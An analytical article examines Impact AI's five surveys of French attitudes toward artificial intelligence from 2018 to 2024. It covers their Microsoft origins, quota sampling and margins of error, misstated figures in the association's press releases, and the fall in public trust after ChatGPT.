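# Impact AI's surveys of French attitudes to artificial intelligence

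## Who commissions the surveys and how they are conducted

Impact AI is a French association of companies, consultancies, start-ups and schools. It promotes the adoption of "responsible AI", its term for artificial intelligence that follows ethical principles, is transparent and limits risks. Since 2018, five surveys have appeared under its name on what people in France know and think about AI and how they expect it to affect their work. The first four, from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2023, form a barometer, a survey that repeats largely the same questions so that readers can compare the answers over time. They cover French adults, with separate results for employees, under the title *Observatoire de la notoriété et de l'image de l'intelligence artificielle en France* (roughly, a monitor of public awareness and the image of AI in France). The fifth, from November 2024, covers only private-sector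 employees and deals mostly with regulation and responsible AI.

### The association and Microsoft

The association began as a Microsoft project. On 29 March 2018, at a Paris summit that coincided with President Macron's new AI plan, Microsoft (2018) announced that its French subsidiary would put $30 million into French AI over three years. The effort consisted of a training programme and a group of "selected Microsoft customers and partners", called "AI Impact" in the English announcement. The first members included AXA, Orange, Engie, Schneider Electric, the railway company SNCF and the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini. They were to work together on AI with visible benefits in health, transport or the environment, follow ethical guidelines that would "instil confidence in the technology", and publish an annual report with recommendations for public authorities.

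Impact AI has since grown. Its *Observatoire de la Notoriété et de l’Image de l’Intelligence Artificielle en France* (2021), a one-page summary of the 2020 results, reports a membership of more than 60 large companies, IT services firms, strategy consultancies, start-ups and schools. Impact AI (2025) counted more than 80 members by January 2025. Microsoft executives still led the association at the time of the second and third editions. Laurence Lafont, who presented the 2019 results in Impact AI's *Observatoire de la Notoriété et de l’Image de l’Intelligence Artificielle en France* (2019), was its president and chief operating officer of Microsoft France. Agnès Van de Walle had succeeded her by the time of the 2020 results. ActuIA's *IFOP survey*, an article in a French trade publication on AI, identifies Van de Walle as Microsoft France's director of partners and start-ups. Christophe Liénard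 was president when the 2024 survey came out.

The tie to Microsoft is closest in the first edition, Ifop's *Notoriété et image de l’Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2018), which exists in two copies. Ifop names Microsoft as its client on the cover of one, dated October 2018, and Impact AI on the cover of the other, dated November and prepared for a presentation on the 6th of that month. Both copies carry the study number 115837, and their fieldwork dates, sample and shared results are identical. It is not clear from either copy which organisation paid. Ifop lists the 2018 survey in its 2020 report as work for Impact AI, so Microsoft may have ordered the study and then handed it to Impact AI, which it had founded seven months earlier, but that is a guess.

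The Microsoft copy has 37 slides, while the November copy has 23 and appears to have been trimmed for a presentation. Several questions appear only in the Microsoft copy, including one on how AI would affect employees' own jobs, where 53% expected rather negative consequences for their job's survival and 21% expected positive ones. The other cuts don't fit well with an attempt to remove bad news. The November copy also leaves out flattering results, such as the 49% of French adults who picked "useful" as the best positive adjective for AI, and it keeps the finding that 65% of employees expected AI to harm employment in general. It also adds boxes beside many charts showing the answers of particular groups.

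### What the sponsor wants from the results

Impact AI's members sell AI, advise on it or use it in their business, and would prefer the public to accept it. The partners of the 2024 survey also have their own interests. KPMG, for example, is an audit and consulting firm that presents itself as a leader in responsible AI, and it helped present the survey, which included questions for employees about how their companies were complying with AI rules.

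Even so, the association can make use of unfavourable results. When trust in AI slipped in 2019, Lafont found that the public's need to become familiar with AI supported the association's mission. When trust rose again in 2020, Van de Walle told the press that people accepted AI within "a framework of trust", which was what the association had been working on for three years. The association can take high trust to mean that people want AI, low trust to mean that they want it to be responsible, and ignorance to mean that someone ought to inform them. It therefore has little reason to alter the percentages, and its influence is more likely to lie in the choice of questions and the conclusions drawn from the answers.

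Ifop's commentary on the 2018 survey appears only in the copy made for Microsoft. In it, Ifop observes that people who use AI more, at home or at work, are more confident about it, and takes this as proof that AI "would gain from being better known and used" ("gagnerait à être davantage connue et utilisée"). But people who already like a technology are also quicker to take it up, and one survey at one moment can't separate that from an effect of use on opinion.

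There are also good reasons to take the figures seriously. Outside polling firms, first Ifop and later Viavoice, conducted the interviews. The published reports give the wording of each question, the group that answered it and any definition interviewers supplied first. For 2020, Ifop broke the answers down by age, occupation, region, education, industry and company size. The firms also published findings unwelcome to companies selling AI, such as the 65% of employees worried about jobs in 2018 and the fall in trust in 2023. Readers can check the press releases against the tables behind them, which many commissioned polls do not allow.

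### The five editions

Most of the details below come from the pollsters' own notes on method. Ifop's notes cover the first three editions, including the one reported in *Notoriété et image de l’Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2020). *Observatoire de la notoriété et de l’image de l’intelligence artificielle en France* (Miquet-Marty, Moreau and Berthelot, 2023) contains the note for the 2023 edition, and *Observatoire de l’IA responsable en entreprise* (Moreau, Carré de Bonnechose and Miquet-Marty, 2025) contains the note for the last. The Global Center for the Future (GCF), which is named alongside Viavoice, is a foresight centre with the same president, so it is not a second independent firm.

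| Edition | Fieldwork | Pollster | Population | People interviewed | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16–19 October 2018 | Ifop | Adults, plus extra employees | 1,004 + 501 = 1,505 (989 employees) | None named; Microsoft is the client in one copy |
| 2019 | 28–31 October 2019 | Ifop | Adults, plus extra employees | 1,004 + 501 = 1,505 (989 employees) | None named |
| 2020 | 25–30 November 2020 | Ifop | Adults, plus extra employees | 1,017 + 507 = 1,524 (986 employees) | None named |
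| 2023 | 12–23 May 2023 | Viavoice and GCF | Adults, plus extra employees | 1,001 + 501 = 1,502 (1,026 employees) | Shown as logos, without names in the text |
| 2024 | 15–25 November 2024 | Viavoice and GCF | Private-sector employees | 1,000 | KPMG in France, BNP Paribas |

The 2019 row is somewhat doubtful. Impact AI's press release of December 2019 dates the fieldwork to October 2018, an obvious slip, since Ifop later gave the same days in 2019. The release and Ifop's 2020 report also give exactly the same sample sizes for 2019 as for 2018. The totals could repeat because a pollster sets them in advance, but the 989 employees include 488 who happened to be in the main sample. Even with quotas on occupation keeping that number roughly steady, an exact repeat would be quite a coincidence. Someone probably copied the 2018 note. The true 2019 figures must be close to these, and a difference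 of a few respondents would not affect the comparison of results.

Impact AI seems to have run no survey in 2021 or 2022. Miquet-Marty and colleagues compare the 2023 results only with those from 2018, 2019 and 2020, and they measure changes from 2020. ActuIA's *Impact AI* lists articles from May 2020 to December 2022, and only one is about a survey, a June 2021 item on the 2020 edition. The first three editions were yearly, but the series then did not measure public opinion for two and a half years after November 2020, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

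The 2024 survey counts as a new start. Impact AI opened its press release by calling it the "first edition" of an observatory of responsible AI, although the next paragraph says "new edition". No other edition appears to have followed.

### Quotas, extra employees and weights

All five surveys used online questionnaires and quota samples. In a quota sample, the pollster recruits people until the sample matches the population on a few traits, whereas in a random sample people are selected by chance, each with a known probability. Once a quota sample has enough women over 65, for example, no more are accepted. For the barometer, the quotas covered sex, age and occupation, within regions and sizes of town. The 2023 sample of the general public was 52% women, 27% people aged 65 or over and 16% residents of the Paris area. For the 2024 survey of employees, Viavoice added quotas for industry and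 company size.

The barometer also has an employee boost, a second sample of about 500 employees that makes the results for employees more precise. With the 507 employees in the 2020 boost, Ifop could report on 986 in total. The main sample of 1,017 adults therefore contained only 479, and results from a group that small are rather rough.

Employees were 47% of the main sample but 65% of all 1,524 respondents, so an unweighted average would far underrepresent pensioners and students. Ifop therefore weighted employees down to their real share of the adult population. If that share was 47%, each employee's answer counts about 0.49 times as much as anyone else's in the results for "the French". Viavoice did the same in 2023. Results for employees alone don't need this correction, since it reduces every employee's weight equally.

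Unequal weights reduce the effective size of a sample. A standard approximation of the effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 2020 this is about 1,340, so the 1,524 weighted respondents give roughly the same precision as 1,340 unweighted ones. The boost therefore also makes the national results slightly more precise.

### How large a change has to be

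In its 2020 report Ifop printed a table of margins of error at the usual 95% level. For a sample of 1,000 people the margin is 3.1 points if the result is 50%, 3.0 points at 40% or 60%, and 2.8 points at 30% or 70%. These values follow from the formula for random samples,

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the result as a fraction and n the number of respondents. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 the square root is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031. If 60% of such a sample trust AI, the share in the whole population should lie between 57% and 63%, and in about one sample in twenty it will lie outside a range of this kind.

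A comparison of two editions involves two such errors, one in each sample. Simply adding them would give 6 points, which is too strict, because it would take two unusually bad samples, wrong in opposite directions, to produce a gap that large. For independent samples the squares of the margins add up instead:

√(3.1² + 3.1²) = 4.4 points.

The same calculation gives 4.2 points for a result of 60% and 4.0 for 70%. With a sample of 1,340, it gives 3.8 points for a result near 50%. A change of less than about 4 points between two editions could therefore easily be due to sampling chance, for both French adults and employees. The threshold is lower for results closer to 0% or 100%, falling to about 2.5 points near 90%. It is much higher for small groups, at about 14 points between two groups of 100 people each, such as the workers of one industry.

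The reports give whole percentages, so a published change of 4 points may be anything from just over 3 to just under 5. The contents page of the 2020 report lists 27 questions, several with many parts. When nothing has changed, about one comparison in twenty still passes the rule's threshold at the 95% level, so anyone who searches the whole report for changes will find a few that are not real. A change that appears in several related questions, or among employees as well as the general public, is better evidence than a 5-point change in a single question, although the two groups overlap and so are not independent tests.

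These calculations assume random samples, but the surveys used quota samples. The formula covers only chance error, and quota samples can have other errors that adding respondents won't fix. Quotas match the sample to the French population by sex, age and occupation, but not by curiosity about technology. People who answer online questionnaires, often as members of a pollster's standing panel, are probably more curious than others of the same age and occupation. People who never go online are missing from the sample. These biases may matter little on most subjects, but in a survey about AI they likely inflate the shares of people who know about AI and use it.

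Such a bias affects comparisons between years less than it affects the figures for a single year. If Ifop's samples overstated positive views of AI by 5 points in both 2018 and 2020, the error would cancel out when the two years were compared. This holds only if recruitment stays the same, and Impact AI changed its pollster between 2020 and 2023.

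## The Ifop surveys of 2018, 2019 and 2020

The first three editions are the easiest in the series to compare because Ifop kept the same method, repeated many of the questions, and set the three years side by side in its 2020 report. The table below shows that report's main results for French adults. The last column gives the smallest change between two editions that passes the 95% test, for an effective sample of 1,340.

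| Share of French adults who… | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have heard of AI | 88% | 91% | 91% | 2.3 points |
| have a good image of AI | 73% | 71% | 77% | 3.3 |
| trust AI | 63% | 58% | 64% | 3.7 |
| have used AI in private life | 21% | 25% | 27% | 3.2 |
| have used AI in professional life | 14% | 17% | 16% | 2.7 |
| have used word suggestions on a phone or tablet | 70% | 72% | 73% | 3.4 |
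| have used a voice assistant | 50% | 51% | 53% | 3.8 |
| have used a chatbot | 31% | 35% | 45% | 3.7 |
| have used face recognition in photos | 28% | 26% | 31% | 3.4 |

### Image and trust

The image of AI probably improved a little between 2018 and 2020. The share of respondents with a good image of it hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, then rose by 6 points in 2020, well beyond what chance would explain. The gain since 2018 was only 4 points, and rounding may exaggerate it. Among employees, the share rose from 71% to 73% and then to 77%. This 6-point gain exceeds the roughly 4 points needed to distinguish a change from chance in their smaller sample.

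Trust fell by 5 points in 2019 and rose by 6 in 2020, ending about where it had started. Both changes pass the test. Employees' trust followed the same pattern (63%, 59%, 63%), but its 4-point changes are just short of the 4.3 points needed for a sample of 989. The dip was probably real, but a reader who compared only two consecutive surveys could have mistaken the fall or the recovery for a lasting trend.

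Nearly all the change was in the mild answers. "Rather trust" went from 58% to 53% and back to 58%, and "rather don't trust" went from 28% to 32% and then to 26%. Those who trusted AI completely stayed at 5% or 6%, and those who didn't trust it at all stayed at 9% or 10%. Ifop's results for this question have no "don't know" category, so people without a view presumably had to pick a side and could easily switch a year later. People don't seem to have been reacting to bad publicity. Among those who had heard of AI, 17% had heard mostly bad things about it in both 2018 and 2019, and 16% had in 2020.

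In 2020, 37% of the people who distrusted AI still had a good image of it. They made up about 13% of all adults. Among people who trusted AI, the most common main reason was its ability to solve complex problems (35%), followed by the professionalism of the people who design it (22%) and the removal of human error (19%).

### Using AI without calling it AI

In 2018 only 21% of French adults said they had ever used a product or service involving AI in their private lives, and 14% in their professional lives. But when Ifop then asked about four specific products, 70% said they had used the word suggestions that correct or complete a text on a phone, and half said they had used a voice assistant such as Siri.

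The 2020 results give a minimum for this gap. Of the 16% of adults who had used AI professionally, 82% had also used it privately, so the professional users add only about 3 points to the 27% who had used it privately. About 30% of adults therefore said they had used AI. But 73% had used word suggestions. Even if that 73% included everyone who said they had used AI, at least 43% of adults had used word suggestions but answered that they had never used AI.

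It is hard to call all of these people wrong. Before asking the question, Ifop had described AI as technologies associated with human intelligence, which understand, reason and draw conclusions from data, and gave conversation with people and driving a car as examples. Someone with that description in mind might reasonably leave out a phone that finishes words. This question, like those on image and trust, measures what people are willing to call AI. When Ifop asked people in 2018 what they knew about AI, 21% of those who had heard of it mentioned robots and 24% had no answer. Many people who said they trusted or distrusted AI were probably not thinking of anything on their own phones.

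Reported private use rose by 6 points in two years, and young people account for much of the increase. Among people aged 18 to 24 it went from 32% to 55%, a rise too large to be chance even in a group of 100 people, while among those aged 50 and over it went from 15% to 17%. The largest change in the table is in chatbot use, which rose from 31% to 45% overall and from 34% to 53% among employees. Most of that increase came after October 2019. The pandemic, which pushed shops and public services online, may be the reason, but Ifop didn't ask about it.

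### Reasons for distrust

Ifop asked people who didn't trust AI to choose the one reason that best explained their distrust. In 2018, 32% chose the destruction of jobs and 28% chose risks to privacy and data protection. Another 18% feared that AI would overtake human intelligence, and 18% chose errors of interpretation.

These percentages cover only the 37% of the sample who distrusted AI. The 32% of them who distrusted it mainly because of jobs were therefore about 12% of the whole sample, or roughly one French adult in eight. About one in ten distrusted it mainly because of privacy.

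The 2019 figures come from Impact AI's press release, which announced that privacy had overtaken employment as the main reason for distrust, by 38% to 30%. With about 600 distrustful people in each sample, a change must reach roughly 6 points to be statistically significant. The 10-point rise for privacy is well above that threshold, but the 2-point fall for jobs is below it. Because the distrustful had grown to 42% of the sample, the share of all adults citing jobs actually rose slightly, from 12% to 13%, while the share citing privacy rose from 10% to 16%. The increase for privacy is about as large as the whole increase in distrust that year.

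Impact AI cited the public debate over the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as background to these results. The law had applied since May 2018, five months before the first survey, so it doesn't explain well why concern grew only afterwards.

In 2020 Ifop changed its list of answers. Malicious use of AI, which the 2018 list had not included, came first with 23%. Jobs and privacy had 19% each, and 15% feared that humans would lose control of AI, also a new answer. Privacy's share had halved in a year, but this doesn't show that concern about it had halved, because people had more answers to choose from and someone afraid of data theft could now choose either privacy or malicious use. Malicious use may not have been the most common fear among the French, since only about 550 people answered the question and a 4-point lead in a group that size could be chance.

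In 2018, Ifop also asked people with a bad image of AI to explain why in their own words. Only 17% mentioned the replacement of humans or the loss of jobs, and 7% mentioned personal data. Others wrote that nothing equals human intelligence (11%), that people would become dependent on the technology (10%) or that it didn't work well enough yet (9%). People with a bad image of AI are a slightly different group from those who distrusted it, but the two overlap heavily. Jobs and privacy seem to be worries that many people pick from a short list but fewer bring up themselves.

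Ifop asked the whole 2020 sample, including people who trusted AI, one question about risk. Asked for the main risk of AI's development, 24% of respondents chose malicious use, 20% the loss of human know-how, 15% dependence on the technology and 14% cybersecurity. Only 6% saw no risk. The list of answers didn't include jobs, so this result can't show whether the wider public worried about jobs less than about misuse.

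### The added "sceptical" answer

A changed list had its clearest effect on a question about support for AI's development. The share of French adults opposed to it ("réfractaire") was 17% in 2018 and 9% in 2020. Taken alone, these figures suggest that opposition to AI nearly halved in two years.

| Opinion closest to the respondent's own | 2018 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports AI's development fully or almost fully | 17% | 17% | 0 |
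| Doesn't particularly support it, but finds AI indispensable | 50% | 37% | −13 |
| Rather sceptical, but not opposed | not offered | 27% | +27 |
| Opposed to AI's development | 17% | 9% | −8 |
| Not interested in the debate | 16% | 10% | −6 |

By 2020 Ifop had added a fifth answer, "rather sceptical" but not opposed, which 27% chose that year. Three of the other answers lost exactly 27 points in total, while the share of full supporters didn't change. The simplest explanation is that mild sceptics had no answer of their own in 2018 and chose various others, so some were counted as opponents. The two surveys sampled different people, so nobody can track how individuals changed their answers, but the rest of the survey supports this explanation. Complete distrust of AI was 9% in 2018 and 10% in 2020, which would be odd if opposition had really halved.

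Among the sceptics of 2020, 72% had a good image of AI and 51% trusted it, compared with 19% and 8% of the remaining opponents. The 2020 question is therefore better, because it separates doubt from rejection, but its results can't be compared with those of 2018. Ifop seems to have recognised this, since its 2020 report gives no earlier figures for the question.

### Questions about the pandemic

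Ifop carried out the 2020 interviews in late November, during France's second lockdown, and added several questions about the health crisis. The first was whether AI solutions were helping to improve the situation, with examples such as patient monitoring, health information and the organisation of work. Of the respondents, 55% answered yes, but only 10% answered "yes, completely".

Ifop also asked how AI had affected particular fields since the crisis began, and this time people could answer "don't know".

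| Field | Rather positive | Rather negative | No effect | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| Organisation of work | 35% | 14% | 19% | 32% |
| Teaching | 32% | 16% | 19% | 33% |
| Climate and environment | 23% | 11% | 29% | 37% |

In every field, about a third of the respondents said they didn't know. The 55% who answered yes to the earlier question and the 45% who answered no must therefore both include many people who had no real idea whether AI was helping. The questions differ in other ways too, but the 40% for health is probably closer to the share who actually had a favourable view of AI's part in the crisis.

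Ifop also asked whether the issues around AI had become more important since the start of the crisis. 47% thought so for health, 43% for the organisation of work, 40% for teaching, 37% for data protection and 25% for climate.

Most respondents (67%) said their own opinion of AI had not changed since the crisis began, while 21% said it had improved and 12% said it had worsened. The net improvement fits the rise in trust from 2019 to 2020, but it is weak evidence that the pandemic caused that rise. People are poor judges of what they used to think, and their answers closely followed their present attitude. Of those who trusted AI, 29% reported an improvement, against 5% of those who didn't. Trust in 2020 was also no higher than in 2018, before the pandemic.

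### What Impact AI announced

The most important error in the 2019 press release concerns trust. Impact AI reported, in both the headline points and the text, that 62% of French people trusted AI, but the figure in Ifop's table is 58%. Impact AI also reported a fall of 5 points since 2018, when the share was 63%. That is correct for 58%, but 62% would be a fall of only 1 point. The error makes AI look more trusted than it was, but it was probably careless rather than an attempt to hide the decline, because Impact AI gave the correct size of the decline in the same sentence. The wrong fieldwork date in the same release also looks like carelessness.

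Other statements in the release go beyond what people answered. Impact AI wrote that only 25% of people thought they used AI in everyday life ("au quotidien"), but the question was whether they had ever used it. It presented health and education as the sectors that AI would affect first, but in Ifop's results for 2019, transport led with 83% and education came fifth of six sectors with 72%. The release quotes Thierry Taboy of the telephone company Orange, who coordinated one of the association's working groups, as finding that nearly half of the French saw AI as both an asset and a threat. Further down, it gives the share who saw AI as neither as more than half, which would leave almost nobody who saw it as only an asset or only a threat.

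In the infographic on the 2020 results, Impact AI gave four changes over time with a percent sign, but the sign doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. A rise from 50% to 55%, for example, is an increase of 5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%.

| Change in the infographic | Closest figures from Ifop | In points | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, "+6%" since 2019 | 58% to 64% | +6 | +10% |
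| Employees who want to learn more about AI at work, "+8%" since 2018 | 62% to 67% | +5 | +8% |
| AI will play an important role in daily life, "+22%" since 2019 | 74.5% to 76% (average of six sectors) | +1.5 | +2% |
| AI as a destroyer of jobs, down "11%" since 2018 | 53% to 42% (employees, about their own job) | −11 | −21% |

The change in trust is in percentage points, while the change in the wish to learn more is relative. The last row is only a likely match. If it is correct, its figure is also in percentage points and describes employees' fears for their own jobs, not what the French in general think about AI and employment.

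The "+22%" is wrong. The 76% is the average for the six sectors in which Ifop asked whether AI would play an important role, and the same average for 2019 was 74.5%. No sector rose by more than 3 points. The error may come from a second question, in which Ifop asked people whether they might use AI themselves in each of these sectors. The 2019 answers to that question average 54%, and someone may have subtracted this from 76% to get 22.

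The infographic's wording also favours the association's programme. According to its heading, trustworthy AI is a priority for three quarters of the French. The actual figure is 73%, made up of 33% who called it essential and 40% who called it "important but not essential". Impact AI also described two thirds of employees as aware that they were badly informed and wanting to learn more. Ifop's question covered only the wish to learn more, which was more common among employees who trusted AI (80%) than among those who didn't (46%).

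### Press coverage

Few journalists seem to have covered these surveys. The only article found is ActuIA's item on the 2020 results, published seven months after the interviews. ActuIA repeated the sample sizes and Van de Walle's statement about a "framework of trust". None of Ifop's questions included that condition. The statement combines separate questions about trust and about the importance of trustworthy AI.

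The 2018 edition circulated mainly as a document and as individual figures. Futura-Mobility, a French transport think tank, hosts the copy Ifop made for Microsoft. The title used there calls the survey a barometer of fears about AI, although 73% of respondents had a good image of AI. Statista's *Knowledge of artificial intelligence among the French 2018* (2018), an entry in a commercial database, includes the awareness question and gives the correct dates, but lists 1,050 respondents instead of Ifop's 1,505.

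## The 2023 survey, after ChatGPT

Impact AI's next survey, the first conducted by Viavoice, took place in May 2023, almost six months after ChatGPT launched. In March, Elon Musk and about a thousand other people had signed an open letter asking for a pause in advanced AI research. Among French adults, the share with a good image of AI had fallen from 77% in 2020 to 58%, and the share who trusted it from 64% to 51%. The falls among employees were smaller, from 77% to 64% for image and from 63% to 56% for trust.

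### How much of the fall is real

Impact AI's 2023 report presents these figures and Ifop's as one continuous series. But Viavoice counted people who gave no answer separately (10% of adults on image and 6% on trust), while Ifop's tables have no such category. The extra category lowers the favourable share even if nobody has changed their mind.

A simple correction is to exclude people who gave no answer. 58% of adults had a good image of AI and 32% a bad one, so the comparable figure is 58/(58 + 32), or 64%. The last column of the table instead shows the smallest possible fall, calculated by counting everyone who gave no answer as favourable.

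| | 2020 | 2023, as published | 2023, without "no answer" | 2023, if all "no answer" were favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: good image | 77% | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| Adults: trust | 64% | 51% | 54% | 57% |
| Employees: good image | 77% | 64% | 70% | 72% |
| Employees: trust | 63% | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Excluding people who gave no answer, the public's image of AI fell by 13 points and its trust in AI by 10. Chance could explain only about 4 points, and even on the most generous assumption the falls are 9 and 7 points. Employees' image of AI also clearly worsened, but their trust may hardly have fallen, because the corrected fall of 4 points is just short of the 4.3 needed to rule out chance.

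The generous assumption probably overstates trust in AI. In 2020, Ifop found that only 31% of people with no interest in the debates about AI trusted it, and they seem the most likely to skip a question about it. If 31% of the 6% who gave no answer in 2023 also trusted AI, total trust would be 53%.

The change of pollster could also have affected the results in other ways. Viavoice may recruit different people, and it named all four degrees of trust in its question, while Ifop mentioned only trust or no trust. A question about past behaviour gives a rough check on whether the samples differ. In 2020, 73% of adults said they had used word suggestions on a phone or tablet. In 2023, 67% said so, or 70% excluding people who gave no answer. The true share who have ever used them can hardly have fallen, so the 3-point difference is probably due to chance or to the new sample. It is much smaller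 than the falls in image and trust.

Viavoice also repeated Ifop's 2020 question on support for AI's development, with the same five answers. Opponents rose from 9% to 15% of adults, while full supporters stayed at 17%. Here too some people (5%) gave no answer, but that can only have reduced the number of opponents, so the public really had become more hostile to AI.

### Who lost trust

In 2020 employees and the general public trusted AI almost equally. By 2023 employees were 5 points more trusting than the public. As employees are about half of all adults, trust among other adults must have fallen from about 65% to about 46%, or to just under 50% excluding people who gave no answer.

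Retired people account for much of this. In 2020, 35% of them distrusted AI, a slightly smaller share than among all adults, but by 2023, 52% did. Retired people were a little over a quarter of the main sample, so a 17-point rise is far too large to be chance, though the change of pollster could still explain part of it. Distrust also rose in rural areas, from 38% to 52%.

Another poll makes a real change more likely. Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023) is a survey of 1,008 adults, conducted on 2 and 3 May for the technology consultancy Talan. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from a written instruction. 68% of respondents had fears about its emergence. The figure was 78% among retired people and 69% among those in the workforce. This question was about fears rather than trust, but the same pollster had found retired people slightly more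 trusting than others in 2020.

Strong opinions had also become more common. From 2018 to 2020 only the mild answers had moved, but by 2023 complete distrust had risen from 10% to 16% among adults and from 8% to 13% among employees. Complete trust also rose, from 7% to 11% among employees and perhaps slightly among the public. The share of adults who "rather" trusted AI fell sharply, from 58% to 43%. Seeing or hearing about ChatGPT may have led many people to form firmer opinions, but Impact AI has no figures between November 2020 and May 2023, and trust could have started to fall long before ChatGPT appeared.

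### Fears about AI

The fears reported in 2023 can't be compared with those of 2020, when Ifop asked distrustful people for a single reason. In 2023, Viavoice asked the 32% of adults with a bad image of AI and let them choose several reasons. They chose about four on average.

| Reason for a bad image of AI | Adults with a bad image | Employees with a bad image |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 67% | 64% |
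| Fear that humans will lose control of AI | 67% | 67% |
| Risks to privacy and data protection | 59% | 59% |
| Destruction of jobs | 58% | 55% |
| Disinformation and fake news | 56% | 54% |
| Fear that AI will surpass human intelligence | 48% | 43% |
| How algorithms are made, and their lack of transparency | 46% | 37% |

Malicious use had 23% in 2020 and 67% in 2023, but with four choices instead of one, almost any reason would have gained.

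The table also shows little about how common these fears were in the country as a whole, because Viavoice did not ask people with a good image of AI for reasons to dislike it. The 58% who chose jobs are only about 19% of all adults. But when Viavoice asked the whole sample about generative AI, 63% expected it to destroy many jobs and 70% saw a risk to personal data, so many people with a good image of AI must have had the same worries.

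In his introduction to the results, Viavoice's president, François Miquet-Marty, wrote that public debate dwelt on collective fascination and anxiety about the future, including warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. He considered this a very reductive way to understand what people thought, citing the fact that the fear of AI surpassing human intelligence ranked only sixth on the list.

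This reading is selective, because the fear that humans will lose control of AI is at least as close to those warnings as the answer he picked, and it tied for first among adults and came first among employees. Miquet-Marty reports the 67% on his next page, but as one of several reservations about new technology. Loss of control can mean something ordinary, such as an automated decision that no one at the bank can correct, so the 67% doesn't prove that people feared a catastrophe. But so many people chose it that another answer's sixth place is weak evidence that people didn't fear one. He is right that most of the other common reasons concern present problems, such as privacy and fake news.

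### Who had used generative AI

Only 15% of adults told Viavoice they had heard of "generative AI". Viavoice then named products such as ChatGPT, Dall-e and Midjourney, and 29% said they had used one, so at least about half of these users had never heard the term. About ten days earlier, Ifop had found that 71% of adults had heard of generative AI, but its question began with a definition and the names of the same products.

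The 29% consists of 23% of adults who had used generative AI in private life and 16% who had used it for work, with some overlap. Among employees, 36% had used it, and 21% had used it for work. Another poll supports these figures. *L'intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail* (Lévy, Reich and Ollivier, 2023), a Toluna Harris survey of 1,000 people for the news agency AEF in June 2023, found that 37% had used such software. Its sample stopped at age 65. If only 6% of older people had used it, which is Ifop's figure for current use in that age group, the result for all adults would be about 29%, the same as Viavoice's. Ifop's total was just 16%, but it had asked whether people use generative AI, not whether they had ever tried it.

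Only 21% of employees said their company allowed generative AI, while 40% said it did not and 35% didn't know. Viavoice describes the 40% as working where generative AI is banned ("proscrite"), but employees were asked only whether it was allowed. An employee whose company had never discussed the matter could reasonably have answered no.

Viavoice found that 21% of employees had used generative AI for work and 21% had permission to, but it doesn't report how far the two groups overlap. In the Talan survey, 68% of people who used generative AI at work and had a superior had not told their superior. The result comes from only about 55 people, so the true share could be anywhere between 55% and 80%, but it suggests that much of the early use was unofficial.

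### Whether use leads to approval

Overall, 47% of adults had a positive opinion of generative AI and 37% a negative one. Among those who had used it, 73% were positive, which implies that about 36% of the others were. Some of this difference comes from the 16% of the sample who had no opinion, most of whom had presumably never used it. Miquet-Marty took users' higher approval as a sign that adoption grows through use, much as Ifop had argued in 2018.

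As in 2018, the users may have been people who already liked the technology. Age and occupation also affect both use and opinion. Among managers, 44% had used generative AI in their private lives, nearly twice the average, and 63% viewed it positively. They might have been just as positive without using it. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after they first used it or, better, give a randomly chosen group access to it.

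Use also didn't go with fewer worries. Lévy and colleagues compared people who had used AI at work with those who had not:

| AI can… | Had used it at work | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| make company processes more efficient | 87% | 73% |
| lead to new skills and occupations | 80% | 66% |
| improve the quality and reliability of work | 73% | 59% |
| eliminate jobs | 80% | 82% |
| call the meaning and value of work into question | 77% | 76% |

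Users saw more benefits but were just as likely to see the harms. Viavoice similarly found that 69% of people who had used generative AI expected it to destroy many jobs, compared with 63% of all adults. Neither poll gives much support to the idea that familiarity removes people's fears.

### Employees' views of AI and work

While trust was falling, employees became more optimistic about AI's effect on employment. The share expecting positive consequences rose from 22% in 2018 to 24% in 2019, 31% in 2020 and 44% in 2023. The share expecting negative consequences fell from 65% in 2018 to 55% in 2020 and 42% in 2023, so the two groups were about equal for the first time.

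This comparison is also imperfect, because until 2020 employees could answer that AI would have no consequences. Viavoice's 2023 tables have no such answer, only a category for people who didn't reply.

| Effect of AI on… | Positive, 2020 → 2023 | Negative, 2020 → 2023 | No consequences, 2020 | No answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| employment in general | 31% → 44% | 55% → 42% | 14% | 14% |
| the survival of their own job | 23% → 38% | 42% → 40% | 35% | 22% |
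| their performance at work | 44% → 54% | 23% → 26% | 33% | 20% |
| their well-being at work | 40% → 51% | 26% → 28% | 34% | 21% |
| their skills | 42% → 50% | 25% → 29% | 33% | 21% |

For employment in general, the change looks real. Few people chose "no consequences" in 2020, and just as few gave no answer in 2023. The negative share fell by as much as the positive share rose. The absence of the "no consequences" option in 2023 could explain this only if nearly all the neutral employees became positive while an equal number of pessimists stopped answering, which is hard to believe.

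The results about employees' own work are less convincing. Viavoice presents them as a rise in positive views, but for performance, well-being and skills the negative share rose too, as one would expect if people who used to answer "no consequences" now had to choose between positive and negative. Some employees still held neutral views. In another question of the same survey, 25% said AI would have no impact on their work, while 35% expected it to help them and 27% expected it to replace some or all of their tasks. Lévy and colleagues also offered a neutral answer when they asked about people's own careers, and 31% chose it, while 38% saw AI as a danger and 31% as an opportunity.

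People can be optimistic about AI's effect on employment and still distrust it, for example because they fear that criminals will misuse it. Employees also lost less trust than other people, if they lost any. But the 44% may be rather high. Lévy and colleagues found that 49% of people aged 18 to 65 saw AI as mainly a danger for employment and human resources, and 36% as an opportunity. Their sample included people without a job, and "danger" is a stronger word than "negative consequences", but they didn't find the even balance between optimists and pessimists that Viavoice did. The direction of change is more certain than the level, especially because a single pollster measured the improvement from 2018 to 2020 using the same question.

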